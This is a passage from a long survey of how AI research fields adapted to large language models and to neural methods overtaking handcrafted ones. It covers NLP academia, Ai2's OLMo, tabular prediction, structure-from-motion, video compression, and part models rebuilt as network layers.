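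She is right that the principle stayed the same, and errors in parsing and specialist translation support her second point. But the work still changed a great deal. A sentiment specialist using the word representations of 2013 had to design a network, and one using BERT still had to train it. Classifying the sentiment of an ordinary review with ChatGPT required neither skill.

### Models from outside the field

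Many language researchers saw the new systems as the work of outsiders. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University who later joined Anthropic, told Quanta that GPT-3 had not really come from the language-processing community, and that the industry groups behind the early work on scale had little contact with academics. But Philipp Koehn, the phrase-based translation researcher and general chair of the 2026 conference, described LLMs in the proceedings as "born out of our community" (ACL, 2026).

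Speech and translation researchers had used language models for decades before GPT-3, and the BERT paper appeared at an ACL conference. But Jurgens (2026) points out in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* that many of the later papers appeared at general machine learning conferences, including those on GPT-3, training models to follow instructions, and prompting them to reason step by step.

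AlexNet's designers had also been outsiders in vision, but other researchers could rebuild their network within about a year. Speech researchers could put a neural network into their own recogniser and adjust both. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model, so language researchers could use it but could not examine its weights or check whether its training data included the test questions. This made it much harder for them to combine their old expertise with the new method, as Girshick had done in vision with R-CNN.

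Researchers disagreed about whether to study such models. Bowman recalled that for a while colleagues frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3. Rogers considered building another benchmark but stopped seeing the point, because testing a company's model felt like "product testing for free". One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues compared LLMs to the Large Hadron Collider, which only a few organisations could build but many physicists use. Most of the other interviewees doubted that experiments on closed models were scientifically valid. In 2024 Beltagy's institute released OLMo, a fully open LLM, so researchers no longer had to rely only on closed ones.

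### Who stayed and where they publish

Jurgens gives a rough idea of how many established researchers stayed. He identified 5,403 people who published at least three language papers between 2015 and 2020, with language making up at least half of their papers. Of these, 4,181 (77%) published another language paper between 2021 and 2026 in the 23 venues he tracked.

Jurgens describes the other 1,222 as having left research entirely, but, as in the other fields, people can stop publishing without leaving research. The figure could also undercount the people who left after ChatGPT, because anyone with one paper in 2021 counted as having stayed. Without the same calculation for an earlier period, it is impossible to say how many would have stopped publishing anyway.

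Those who stayed began to publish more at general machine learning conferences, which accounted for about 4% of their papers in 2015 and 31% in 2025. The share at ACL venues was nearly 80% until 2020 and fell to 63% in 2025. More than half of the rise at general conferences came from researchers sending the same kinds of work to different conferences, and the rest mostly from changes of topic. Researchers had an incentive to switch, since papers at the general conferences received about 75% more citations than similar ones at ACL venues. Newcomers also publish less at ACL venues than they used to. Among those who published their first lead-author paper in 2019, 84% published most of their first three at ACL venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024.

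The ACL's own conference received 12,148 submissions in 2026, up from just over 8,300 in 2025 (ACL, *2025Q3 Reports*), and accepted 2,296 papers for the main programme, up from 1,699. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts 5 papers there on the topic "large language models" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. Research on African languages has shifted similarly. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counts 25 papers on labelling parts of speech in 2020 and 8 in 2024, while papers on generating text rose from 14 in 2022 to 40 in 2024.

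Some of the newer work draws on older interests. The 2026 conference had a symposium on linguistics in the era of LLMs and received 124 submissions on its special theme, how to explain what models do.

In *Thoughts On the State of NLP*, Hovy (2026), who has spent an entire academic career in the ACL community, worries that it is losing its distinct point of view by chasing higher benchmark scores. People in other fields can also now build language systems without the community's help, which makes its expertise less exclusive. Hovy quotes a question from a keynote by Pascale Fung: "What is NLP if everyone is doing NLP?" Hovy is content for models to do the coding, but thinks researchers are still needed to decide which questions are worth asking.

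## What university researchers were advised to do, and how it worked out

At the language conference held just after ChatGPT's release, people kept asking what was left to work on. Several groups published answers the following year. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) gave the broadest list, with 13 strategies for academics who could not afford the computers that companies use. Togelius and Yannakakis, both tenured professors who apply AI to video games, wrote mainly for junior colleagues. They did not rank the strategies, but they were frank about the drawbacks.

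| Group | Strategy | Reasoning | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scale | Test ideas on toy problems | A simple task can show that a method has an advantage | Less publicity and perhaps less funding; language is hard to shrink |
| Small scale | Build small models | They run on everyday devices and are easier to explain | They can only do so much |
| Small scale | Use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | It needs no large dataset | The trials take a lot of computing |
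| Reuse | Fine-tune released models | It saves time and effort | It may fail on data unlike the model's training data |
| Analysis | Study released models, or try to break them | Nobody understands them well | The results may mostly help richer groups build better models |
| Ignored problems | Work in a specialised field | Companies take little interest in it | Leading AI conferences may reject the papers |
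| Ignored problems | Pick a problem few people care about yet | It may become important | It is risky and can be lonely |
| Ignored problems | Try methods that shouldn't work | Failure costs a university less than a company | Universities and funders reward safe work |
| Ignored problems | Do research that would embarrass a company | Companies avoid bad publicity | It suits people with a secure post, or none to lose |
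| Pooling | Try to scale up anyway | Scaling works | It costs too much, and students need papers of their own |
| Companies | Found a startup | It brings real-world data and more computing | Most startups do development, not research |
| Companies | Collaborate with a company or join one | It has the data and computers | It may not allow publication |
| None | Give up on high-impact work | Plenty of small questions remain | Few people became researchers for this |

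They doubted that a university could scale up alone. Training an AI agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft had taken 720 graphics processors nine days. They put the cost at a few hundred thousand dollars, and most experiments don't work the first time. They hoped universities would build large open models together, as an alliance of universities and companies had just done with StarCoder, a model that writes code.

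### Three agendas for language researchers

*Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023) came from a University of Michigan laboratory made up largely of students. The group wrote ideas on sticky notes and sorted them into 14 areas with 45 research directions. Each direction had to be big enough for a doctoral thesis and possible to pursue on a university's computers, without paid access to a company's model. The areas included languages with little text, how children learn to speak, and non-verbal communication such as sign language.

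Li, Han and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Defining a New NLP Playground* that dozens of theses had lost their point because each had improved one small step in a process that no longer seemed necessary. They proposed more than 20 thesis topics, ranging from the theory of how LLMs learn from examples in a prompt to applications in chemistry, medicine and education.

Saphra and colleagues, who had compared the arrival of LLMs with Google's lead in translation in 2005, objected that both the Michigan list and *Choose Your Weapon* mostly helped people avoid the problems large models handled well, when many researchers cared about those problems. They advised these researchers to design more efficient algorithms, try methods that might suit future hardware, and improve the ways of measuring quality. A good measure can also guide training, as BLEU did in phrase-based translation, and inventing one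 requires more thought than computing power.

All three agendas recommended learning from less data and improving evaluation. Ignat's and Saphra's groups wanted more work on neglected languages. Li's group, like Togelius and Yannakakis, recommended working with experts in other disciplines.

### Reusing models and working small

Most university researchers did not train large models from scratch. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 34,828 papers accepted by eight AI conferences from 2022 to 2024 for work on foundation models. These are large models, mainly LLMs, that people can adapt to many tasks. The share of papers on foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024, and universities produced about three quarters of them. About 49% of these papers dealt with using finished models, 36% with training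 them further, and only 13% with the initial training. Researchers most often used Llama, a family of models that Meta lets people download.

The median paper used four graphics processors. That figure is probably too low, because only about 17% of papers gave a number, and 46% of the first authors in a check of 140 papers said they had used more than they reported. Even so, many university laboratories could run a project of this kind. Li and colleagues were too pessimistic in October 2023, when they thought it unlikely that any company would give researchers free access to an LLM.

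Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example of successful reuse. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead the project, describes it in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. The team took the base version of Llama 3, from before Meta's post-training (the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions), and tried to do that stage better than Meta had. Their 2024 paper named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training favours the attempts that pass.

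The advantage did not last. Lambert writes that the team reacted too slowly to the reasoning models that followed, although it had been doing similar work. He thinks that by 2026 fully open post-training methods were about as far behind the companies' methods as they had ever been, and the gap was growing.

Small models have been most useful for questions about how models learn. Pythia, released in 2023, is a family of models of several sizes, all trained the same way, with copies saved during training. Researchers can compare the sizes and stages of training directly, which is impossible with a single large model whose owner releases only the final version. They have used Pythia to study how models memorise text and acquire new abilities, according to *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), Ai2's announcement of a newer family with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights.

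Developing a method on a small scale in the hope that it will also help large models is much riskier. The translation researchers who added grammar to phrase-based systems did this and produced nothing lasting. Saphra and colleagues argue that more data often brings the same improvement as built-in knowledge did. They are more hopeful about efficiency, because an algorithm that saves computing on a cheap machine will usually save it on an expensive one too. BERT was too expensive for many small laboratories in 2018, but within a few years it ran on an ordinary laptop.

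### Studying other people's models

Analysis has worked best on models whose training data is public. Someone who finds an odd answer from one of these models can search the training data for its source. Ai2, which has an interest in advertising its open releases, lists several findings that outsiders made with them, including unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text.

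Studies of closed models have been harder to build on. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, found in late 2023 that the latest GPT models seemed good at multiplication but were very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. She told Quanta Magazine that some people reacted as though her paper had hurt their baby. She spent 2024 mainly on the limits of LLMs, then began to think about other problems, partly to avoid being only a "negative naysayer". Findings about a closed model also go out of date when the company replaces it. The Yale linguist Thomas McCoy thinks that anyone studying an AI system's abilities should choose one with accessible training data, and complained that people in the field had turned from scientists into "LLM-ologists".

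### Problems that companies ignore

Togelius and Yannakakis had followed this strategy themselves. They helped found research on procedural content generation, in which programs create game levels and other material, when it was a very small niche. About 15 years later, it had also become useful for training reinforcement learning programs to cope with unfamiliar situations. But they chose this success from their own careers, and researchers whose niches never became important had less reason to write such an article.

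By 2026 the niche had a new problem, because AI agents could do some of the research themselves. In *Where we're at*, a message to two mailing lists for game researchers, Togelius (2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to think of an idea, run the experiments and write a paper in the style of Togelius and Yannakakis. The agent finished in about an hour. Togelius found the paper boring but technically fine, and thought it had a decent chance of being accepted at the field's own conferences.

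Peter Mawhorter, another member of the lists, disagreed. He replied with a list of 18 faults, then revealed that he had made up many of them to show how much work it would be to check them all. The faults he stood by included a citation of an article that does not exist and a discussion that misdescribed the results. He thought a researcher who checked such a paper properly would save little or no time. The two disagreed about quality, but neither doubted that people could now flood a small conference with such papers. The general-purpose tools that large companies sell can affect a specialised field even if those companies ignore it.

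Companies can also take an interest in a neglected topic later. Ignat's and Saphra's groups both recommended translation for neglected languages, which had little commercial appeal. But Tencent's 2026 translation model scored far higher than its predecessor on 64 less common languages. Thousands of other languages remain, but a thesis on one of those 64 would now need to offer more than a better score.

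In *Where are we and what now* (2026), a machine learning theorist guesses that perhaps ten theory and methods papers out of a hundred thousand brought large practical gains to the whole field. If that is roughly right, a university system should fund many projects on methods that seem unlikely to work, but a student can't count on any one of them succeeding.

### OLMo and the cost of building in the open

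Ai2's OLMo is the best-documented attempt to build LLMs openly outside the largest companies. Ai2 is a nonprofit institute with more resources than most university laboratories, so most academics would find it harder to do the same. It released the first OLMo in early 2024. Ai2's *Olmo 3* followed in November 2025, along with its training data and the whole process used to make it. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia awarded the institute a combined $152 million to build open models for science, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*.

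Lambert says the models were far from the best available, even among models of similar size. He thinks they were influential because other researchers could use them to ask precise questions about training. He recalls visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on them.

At least ten former staff of the institute, including the core of the OLMo group, then joined Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, had said in March 2026 that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that people with knowledge of the matter expected the institute's main funder to favour applications over building open models. The funder said that Ai2's work and mission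 had not changed.

Ai2 has continued without them. The $152 million project has a new computing cluster, and Olmicro came out in November 2026. With a mix of philanthropic, public and company money, Ai2 has produced tools that many academics use, but it could not keep up with the leading companies or keep the people who had built its models.

### Moving to a company

Some academics work for a university and a company at the same time. Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, three of the senior people who left Ai2 for Microsoft, kept their university posts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Togelius and Yannakakis co-founded a games company, modl.ai, while remaining professors. They believed they had more direct influence on the games industry through the company, but they published many more papers with their university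 teams.

Events at Hugging Face show how much luck and timing matter. Lambert joined the company in May 2022, looking for a well-paid research job with intellectual freedom. After ChatGPT came out, he used his background in reinforcement learning to write a post on how models like it learn from human preferences. The post spread widely, and the company had him build a team to work on the subject. Around the same time, the company made the cuts that Nazneen Rajani recalled, and its remaining researchers lost the freedom that had attracted people like Lambert.

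The departures also created opportunities for those who stayed in open research. Lambert attributes much of his rise to senior scientists moving to companies that publish little, just as public interest in AI was growing.

### When the gap closes first

The main risk of choosing a problem because current models handle it badly is that a new model will handle it well before the research is finished. In translation, for example, Ignat and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that general-purpose LLMs did not perform as well as models trained specifically to translate. A student who began a five-year doctorate that autumn, planning to extend the specialised models' lead, would have found that lead gone by 2026, with two years left. In the 2025 translation contest, the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 of the 15 language pairs. In Tencent's 2026 tests, the best general model led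 the best specialised one by 7 points on one method of judging and by 2 on the other.

A short project would have been much safer. Researchers surveyed by Hao and colleagues took a median of 123 days over a project, so someone who started in June 2023 could have finished by October. The student could also have built LLMs into translation systems, as Ignat and colleagues suggested in the same passage. Most entrants in the 2025 contest used LLMs. The advice about what to try was good, although the observation about what models could not do was out of date within about two years.

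Ignat and colleagues had seen part of this danger. They deliberately left out tasks such as summarisation and extracting facts from text, where LLMs merely scored lower than other methods. Li and colleagues instead argued that benchmarks should include more hard tasks of this kind, citing a study in which LLMs did 25.2% to 68.5% worse than much smaller specialised models on nearly all fact-extraction tasks. They knew that new models would soon master a fixed benchmark, so they suggested benchmarks that people keep updating, whose maintainers still have work to do after a model passes the current version.

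### Comparing people instead of cases

None of these sources compares people who followed different strategies. Lambert, Choi and Togelius are all prominent, and a student who fine-tuned Llama for two years and then left research probably wouldn't appear in an interview or a farewell post. Hao and colleagues counted mostly accepted papers, so their figures show what was publishable but not how many similar projects failed.

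Jurgens tracked where established language researchers published and found that the shift towards general machine learning conferences was about the same at every career stage. Jurgens didn't track which strategy they chose, so we can't tell from this work whether people who analysed models did better than people who moved to neglected languages.

A useful study would group researchers by the kind of work they took up in 2023 and compare their jobs and publications several years later. It would also have to match people who had similar posts and computing power at the start, because otherwise a strategy popular at rich universities would look better than it was. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more-cited papers, but such institutions often have better reputations and connections too.

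## Fields where handcrafted methods held out

In some fields, researchers had little reason to change methods for more than ten years after AlexNet, because neural networks kept performing worse than the methods they already had. Boosted decision trees remained the usual choice for making predictions from tables of data. People who made 3D maps from photographs kept using SIFT long after image recognition researchers had stopped. Video was still sent in formats that engineers had designed by hand. Since about 2024, networks have caught up on many of these tasks, so it is now possible to check the usual explanations for why handcrafted methods last in a field: too little data, physics that is known exactly, limits on speed or power, and a need for guarantees.

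### Tables of data

A table might have a row for each house sold, with columns for its floor area, age and district, and a price to predict. A decision tree asks about one column at a time, for example whether the area is over 120 square metres, and gives the same prediction for all rows with the same answers. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each of which tries to correct the errors of the trees before it:

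Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x)

Fₘ is the prediction after m trees, hₘ is the newest tree and η is a small step size. Suppose the first guess for every house is 300,000 and one large house sold for 400,000. If the first tree predicts a correction of 80,000 for large houses and η is 0.1, the prediction rises to 308,000, leaving an error of 92,000 for the next tree to reduce. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs of this kind. The software chooses the questions in each tree, but specialists still prepared the columns and tuned the settings by hand. Hutter (2026) writes in *The foundation model revolution for tabular data* that this often took months for each new dataset.

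Many papers reported that a new neural network had beaten boosted trees, but the results often failed to hold up on other tables. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four networks on the same 45 tables, using up to 10,000 training rows from each. They tried about 400 random settings per method on each table. The tree methods were ahead no matter how many settings were tried, and they also trained faster.

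To find out why, the team altered the tables. When they smoothed the answers in the training data, so that similar rows had similar answers, the trees became much less accurate but the networks hardly changed. The networks had evidently been missing sudden jumps that the trees could learn. Adding columns of random numbers hurt plain networks more than trees, which matters because many real tables contain useless columns. When the team replaced the columns with mixtures of them, such as 0.6 × age + 0.8 × weight, the networks overtook the trees. The trees fell behind because they rely on each column meaning something by itself. A plain network learns equally well from any such mixture, so it has to discover the meaningful columns from the data.

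These networks had to learn each table from scratch. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented in *Nature*, learns beforehand from artificial tables. A program invents random chains of cause and effect between columns, generates rows from them and hides some of the answers, and the network learns to fill these in. Given a real table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the rest without changing its weights. In the 2026 version, the last step is a weighted average of the known answers:

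p = Σₙ αₙ yₙ

The network sets the weights αₙ by how relevant each known row is to the new one. If it gives three past borrowers weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, it estimates the new borrower's risk of default at 0.7.

In *TabPFN-3* (2026), TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, reports that the *Nature* version was the first pretrained network for tables to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. It handled up to 10,000 rows. The explanations from 2022 were still useful, because designers learned from them what a network needed. For instance, artificial tables can include sudden jumps, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) generates some of its tables with tree ensembles.

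On tables like those in the 2022 test, boosted trees now rank well below the top methods. In October 2026, the best tuned versions of LightGBM and XGBoost ranked 25th and 36th of 99 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. On BeyondArena, a more varied set of 142 tables, they ranked 19th and 25th of 41.

*Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced BeyondArena, found that pretrained networks were clearly better on half the tables and level with the best other method on another 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on "grouped" tables, where the task might be to predict outcomes at a hospital absent from the training data. None of the other properties the team tested made a significant difference after accounting for these two. Several of the paper's contributors work at Prior Labs or helped build the pretrained networks, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate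 these weaknesses. The team also tried only 25 settings for each older method, so more tuning might have widened the older methods' lead.

Even there, trees are no longer the main competition. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the best results on large and grouped tables come from ordinary neural networks tuned separately for each table. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, its new model matches the best older methods. In some of these tests, however, Prior Labs let the model see which group each row belonged to, which the benchmark's own procedure does not do.

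### Maps from photographs

To reconstruct a building from photographs, a program has to work out where each camera was and where each point on the building is. The classical method, structure-from-motion, finds distinctive points in every photograph, usually with SIFT, and matches the ones that look alike. If the same window corner appears in several photographs, the lines of sight to it should meet at one place. The final step, bundle adjustment, shifts all the cameras and points until they fit the photographs as closely as possible:

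minimise Σ ‖xᵢⱼ − π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ)‖²

xᵢⱼ is the pixel where point j appears in photograph i, Cᵢ describes the camera, and Xⱼ is the point's estimated position in space. The function π uses the equation of perspective to calculate the pixel where that camera should see that point. If a point appears at pixel (400, 300) and the current estimate predicts (403, 304), the error is 5 pixels and adds 5² = 25 to the sum. A robot or phone can later find its position by matching a new photograph against the finished map. Many researchers use COLMAP, a free program that Johannes Schönberger co-developed.

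Two neural networks compete directly with this method. DUSt3R takes a pair of photographs and outputs a 3D position for every pixel, but it needs a separate step to align more than two photographs. VGGT processes all the photographs in a single pass and outputs the camera parameters and the shape of the scene.

In *An Evaluation of DUSt3R/MASt3R/VGGT 3D Reconstruction on Photogrammetric Aerial Blocks* (2025), VGGT did badly on 191 aerial photographs. Its camera positions were off by up to 42 metres, and the same buildings appeared in several places. COLMAP produced three separate models instead of one, but each was consistent.

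Meza, Oswald and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis*, found that the networks were orders of magnitude faster than classical methods but significantly less accurate. The best compromise was to start from a network's estimates and refine them with matched points and bundle adjustment. Classical programs could also run much faster, often with little loss of accuracy, by using 512 points per photograph instead of COLMAP's usual 8,192. However, the photographs were evenly lit and overlapped well, which suits the classical method.

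Classical structure-from-motion does much worse on blank walls, photographs with little overlap, cameras that turn without moving, and buildings whose sides look the same. Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys report in *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (2026) that networks solve several of these problems, but that most run out of memory after a few hundred photographs and sometimes get worse when given more. Their system uses a network on small groups of overlapping photographs, then joins the results with classical geometry. It can handle tens of thousands of photographs.

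The networks are improving quickly. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to VGGT with up to 10 billion weights. On a set of computer-animated scenes, it raised the best score for camera accuracy within three degrees from 22.5 to 40.0. But this test used ten frames per scene and did not include COLMAP, and its three-degree limit was looser than that of Meza and colleagues, who counted a camera as correct only if it was within one degree and five centimetres. The result therefore doesn't show that networks can match classical methods at precise mapping. *Refin3R* (November 2026) still described such networks as often inconsistent between views and imprecise in local detail.

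Researchers also disagree about which classical parts to keep. Meza and colleagues keep point matching and bundle adjustment. *On-the-Fly3R* (2026), a system for drones, replaces both with a network but keeps classical methods for choosing overlapping photographs and checking that they fit together.

### Video compression

A video codec stores video in fewer bits. In a designed codec, the encoder divides each frame into blocks, predicts each block from a similar one elsewhere, and stores a rounded version of the difference. It chooses between ways of storing a block by finding the lowest value of

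J = D + λR

where D is the error in the picture, R is the number of bits and λ sets how much each bit counts. An option with an error of 100 and 20 bits scores 120 when λ is 1, so it loses to one with an error of 60 and 50 bits, which scores 110. When λ is 2, the scores are 140 and 160, and the cheaper option wins. Most neural codecs minimise a similar sum, but they learn how to describe the picture from examples.

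Researchers usually compare neural video codecs with VTM, the reference software for the VVC standard, which shows how well the standard can compress when speed doesn't matter. In the tests reported in *URVC* (2026), a neural codec from 2024, DCVC-FM, needed 25.2% fewer bits than VTM for the same quality, but it was slow. The codec in *Real-Time Neural Video Compression with Unified Intra and Inter Coding* (2025) needed 35.7% fewer bits than VTM and encoded 65 frames a second, about 25 times as fast as DCVC-FM.

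Handcrafted codecs are stronger when they can also predict a frame from later ones, a mode that suits films better than video calls. The neural codec in *Fine-Grained Motion Compression and Selective Temporal Fusion for Neural B-Frame Video Coding* (2025) only roughly matched VTM in that mode. *Video Compression with Graph-inspired Neural Representation* (2026) describes a codec that saved 14.7% on one set of videos but did worse than VTM on another.

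The neural advantage also shrinks when computing power is limited. *Ultra-lightweight Neural Video Representation Compression* (2025) reports a saving of at most 5.3% over x265, a widely used encoder for the older HEVC standard. The codec in *Enhanced Neural Video Representation Compression Across Extreme Complexity and Quality Scales* (2026) comes in four sizes. The smallest clearly beat x265, but only the two largest beat VTM. Comparisons of running time are uneven because researchers usually run designed codecs on ordinary processors and neural ones on graphics processors. Phones and televisions have dedicated chips for designed formats, so smaller files may not persuade manufacturers to switch.

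### Which explanations held up

| Field | When networks caught up on standard tests | Where older methods still led in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 2025, for up to 10,000 rows | More than 100,000 rows; predictions about new groups |
| Maps from photographs | Ahead on some difficult scenes, but not yet on precise mapping | Large sets of overlapping photographs |
| Video compression | By 2024 on file size, 2025 in real time | Some tests that allow prediction from later frames; probably the cheapest devices |

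A shortage of data did not reliably predict how long a field's handcrafted methods would hold out. Pretrained networks won first on small tables, where data was scarcest, and had the most trouble with large ones. Artificial tables had made up for the lack of real examples. Mapping did lack data, but the older methods helped to supply it. Wang and colleagues began with 40 million videos and used SIFT, COLMAP and other tools to work out the camera positions for the most suitable ones. A classifier that included XGBoost and CatBoost then removed bad reconstructions, leaving 800,000 usable sequences. In a separate test, increasing the training data from about 2,000 sequences to 2 million reduced their network's error from 0.275 to 0.073. Handcrafted video compression held out for over a decade even though data was plentiful, since any video can serve as its own training example.

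Exact physics helps explain which parts of a method lasted. The perspective equation doesn't determine which window corner in one photograph matches which corner in another, and researchers had built networks for this matching step before they tried to replace the whole method. Bundle adjustment, which uses the equation directly, remains the final step in several of the best systems. But handcrafted methods lasted about as long for tables and video compression, which have no comparable equation.

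Computing limits are a better guide to where the older methods still lead. Above about 128,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5's running time quadruples each time the number of rows doubles. Memory limits how many photographs a mapping network can take, and the limited computing power of small devices restricts neural codecs. But these limits can change quickly. TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows in 2023 and a million in 2026. Computing limits also don't explain why even small grouped tables were difficult.

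The need for guarantees is harder to judge as an explanation, because benchmarks measure average accuracy, not whether a user can trust a particular result. The aerial test partly supports it, since a surveyor could do more with three consistent partial maps than with one that repeats buildings. But boosted trees offer no guarantee that their predictions will hold at a new hospital, so the need for guarantees can't be the main reason they stayed ahead for so long.

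### Whether it paid to stay

Specialists in boosted trees benefited from keeping their methods for about 12 years after AlexNet. Someone who switched to neural networks for tabular data in 2015 would have spent most of the next decade working on methods that usually performed worse. Those who waited could still switch later. Léo Grinsztajn, first author of the 2022 comparison, was also first author of the TabPFN-2.5 report in November 2025, and Gaël Varoquaux co-wrote a paper on a competing pretrained network in 2026. Frank Hutter, one of TabPFN's developers, had earlier worked on software that chose and tuned conventional methods automatically.

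Knowing what real tables look like also remained useful. Cheng and colleagues kept an existing network design and improved only the artificial tables used to train it. On TabArena's tables with numerical answers, this raised its rating from 1,688 to 1,916, and changes to the design added another 108 points. But on classification, the better tables added only 12 points and the new design added 64. Companies now value this work highly. *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots* (Stan, 2026) reports that the software company SAP completed its purchase of Prior Labs in July 2026.

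Mapping specialists have had at least 14 years to adapt to deep learning, and the best of them may not have to choose between old and new methods. Schönberger co-wrote both the VGGT-Ω paper and the 2026 paper on combining networks with classical geometry. Andrea Vedaldi, who was on the Oxford team that lost to AlexNet in 2012, also co-wrote the VGGT-Ω paper. Hand-designed codecs stayed ahead of learned ones for about as long, but the test results don't show what happened to the engineers who built them.

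These are again prominent researchers, whereas most people who used boosted trees worked for banks, hospitals and shops and rarely published. Hutter says that pretrained networks replace much of the preparation and tuning these people did, but he has a stake in the technology, and the benchmarks don't cover jobs. The change may also be slower in practice. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no clear advantage for the new networks in medicine. People who understand the data are also still needed. After limited success with AI agents, the BeyondArena team checked 1,128 tables by hand and accepted 142.

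## Handcrafted ideas that returned inside neural networks

In 3D mapping, classical geometry survived as a separate program working alongside a network. Researchers have also rebuilt several handcrafted methods as parts of networks. They usually had to replace all-or-nothing choices, which gradient descent can't train, and have the network learn values that the older methods had fixed in advance. Those who rebuilt part models, sequence training for speech, back-translation and the pooling of image patches were mostly specialists in the older methods, though rarely their inventors. Outsiders developed attention, the network counterpart of word alignment.

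### Part models as network layers

The deformable part model searches an image for an object by scoring the object and its parts, with a penalty for parts that are out of place. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Girshick, Iandola and colleagues showed that a network layer can do the calculation in each step of this search.

| Step in the part model | Layer in the network |
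|---|---|
| Compare every template with every position in the image | A convolution, which applies the same weights at every position |
| Move each part to the position with the best score after the penalty | "Distance transform pooling" |
| Add the part scores to the whole-object score, allowing for where each part should be | A convolution whose weights are all zero except for a single one per template |
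| Keep the best of several versions of the object, such as different views of a car | A "maxout" unit, which passes on its largest input |

Pooling combines the scores from neighbouring positions. For a part whose usual position is p, the part model computes

D(p) = max over q of [f(q) − d(p − q)]

where f(q) is how well the part matches at position q and d is the penalty for distance. Suppose the penalty is half the squared distance, and the part scores 5 at its usual position, 9 two squares away and 12 four squares away. After the penalties these become 5, 7 and 4, so the layer passes on 7. The max pooling in ordinary networks is a special case, with no penalty inside a small window and an infinite one outside it.

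The match is exact only because the search finishes in a fixed number of steps. Models whose parts constrain each other in loops need repeated approximation, so they have no equivalent network of fixed depth.

The team then replaced the HOG features with the output of AlexNet's fifth layer and tested the result on the 2007 PASCAL detection benchmark.

| Features | Explicit parts | Mean average precision |
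|---|---|---|
| HOG | None | 25.2% |
| HOG | 8 | 33.7% |
| Network | None | 43.3% |
| Network | 8 | 44.4% |
| Network, with features allowed to shift slightly | None | 45.2% |
| R-CNN without fine-tuning | None | 44.2% |
| R-CNN with fine-tuning and box correction | None | 58.5% |

Modelling parts explicitly added 8.5 points with HOG features but only 1.1 with network features. Girshick and colleagues suspected that the network's fifth layer already detected parts, since some of its features responded to cat heads or human faces. Their own best model had no explicit parts. Rebuilding the part model as a network therefore showed that explicit parts were largely redundant when the features came from a network.

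The 58.5% in the last row isn't a fair comparison, because the part model's network had no further training on detection. Others trained such a system as a whole. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) describes a detector that learns where to place parts without labels for them, and reports that this improved both naming and locating objects.

Ross Girshick was well placed to make the connection because he had co-written a 2010 journal paper on part models. He and his colleagues also credited Ouyang and Wang, whose 2013 pedestrian detector had a similar layer for moving parts. Neural network researchers had recently introduced maxout as a new kind of unit, but part models already used the same operation.

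### From Gaussian mixtures to lattice-free MMI

The simplest way to train a speech recogniser is to make the recorded sounds as probable as possible given the correct words. This is the best approach if the model is right, but HMMs assume that each frame of sound is independent of its neighbours once the state is known, which is false. Bell (2019), in *Lattice-free MMI training*, a university lecture, quotes Peter Brown arguing in 1987 for a criterion that doesn't presuppose a correct model. This criterion, maximum mutual information (MMI), compares the correct words with the alternatives:

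F = Σᵤ log [ p(Xᵤ | Wᵤ) P(Wᵤ) / Σ p(Xᵤ | W) P(W) ]

Xᵤ is the sound of utterance u, Wᵤ is its correct transcript, and the sum in the denominator is over every possible word sequence W. Suppose the correct transcript scores 0.006 and the only serious alternative scores 0.002. The fraction is then 0.006 / 0.008 = 0.75. Doubling both scores leaves the fraction at 0.75, although this would be an improvement under the simpler criterion. Halving only the alternative's score raises the fraction to 0.86.

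The same calculation can be used to train mixture systems and neural networks. For each state at each moment, the training program computes the state's probability given the correct transcript and its probability given all possible transcripts. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the network receives a correction of 0.3 in favour of that state, and backpropagation uses it to adjust the weights. In a mixture system, formulas use the two sets of probabilities to adjust the bell curves.

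The hard part of sequence training is summing over all word sequences. For mixture models, researchers first trained a recogniser in the simpler way, then used it to list the plausible word sequences for each recording in a compact diagram called a lattice. They did the same when they first applied sequence training to deep networks.

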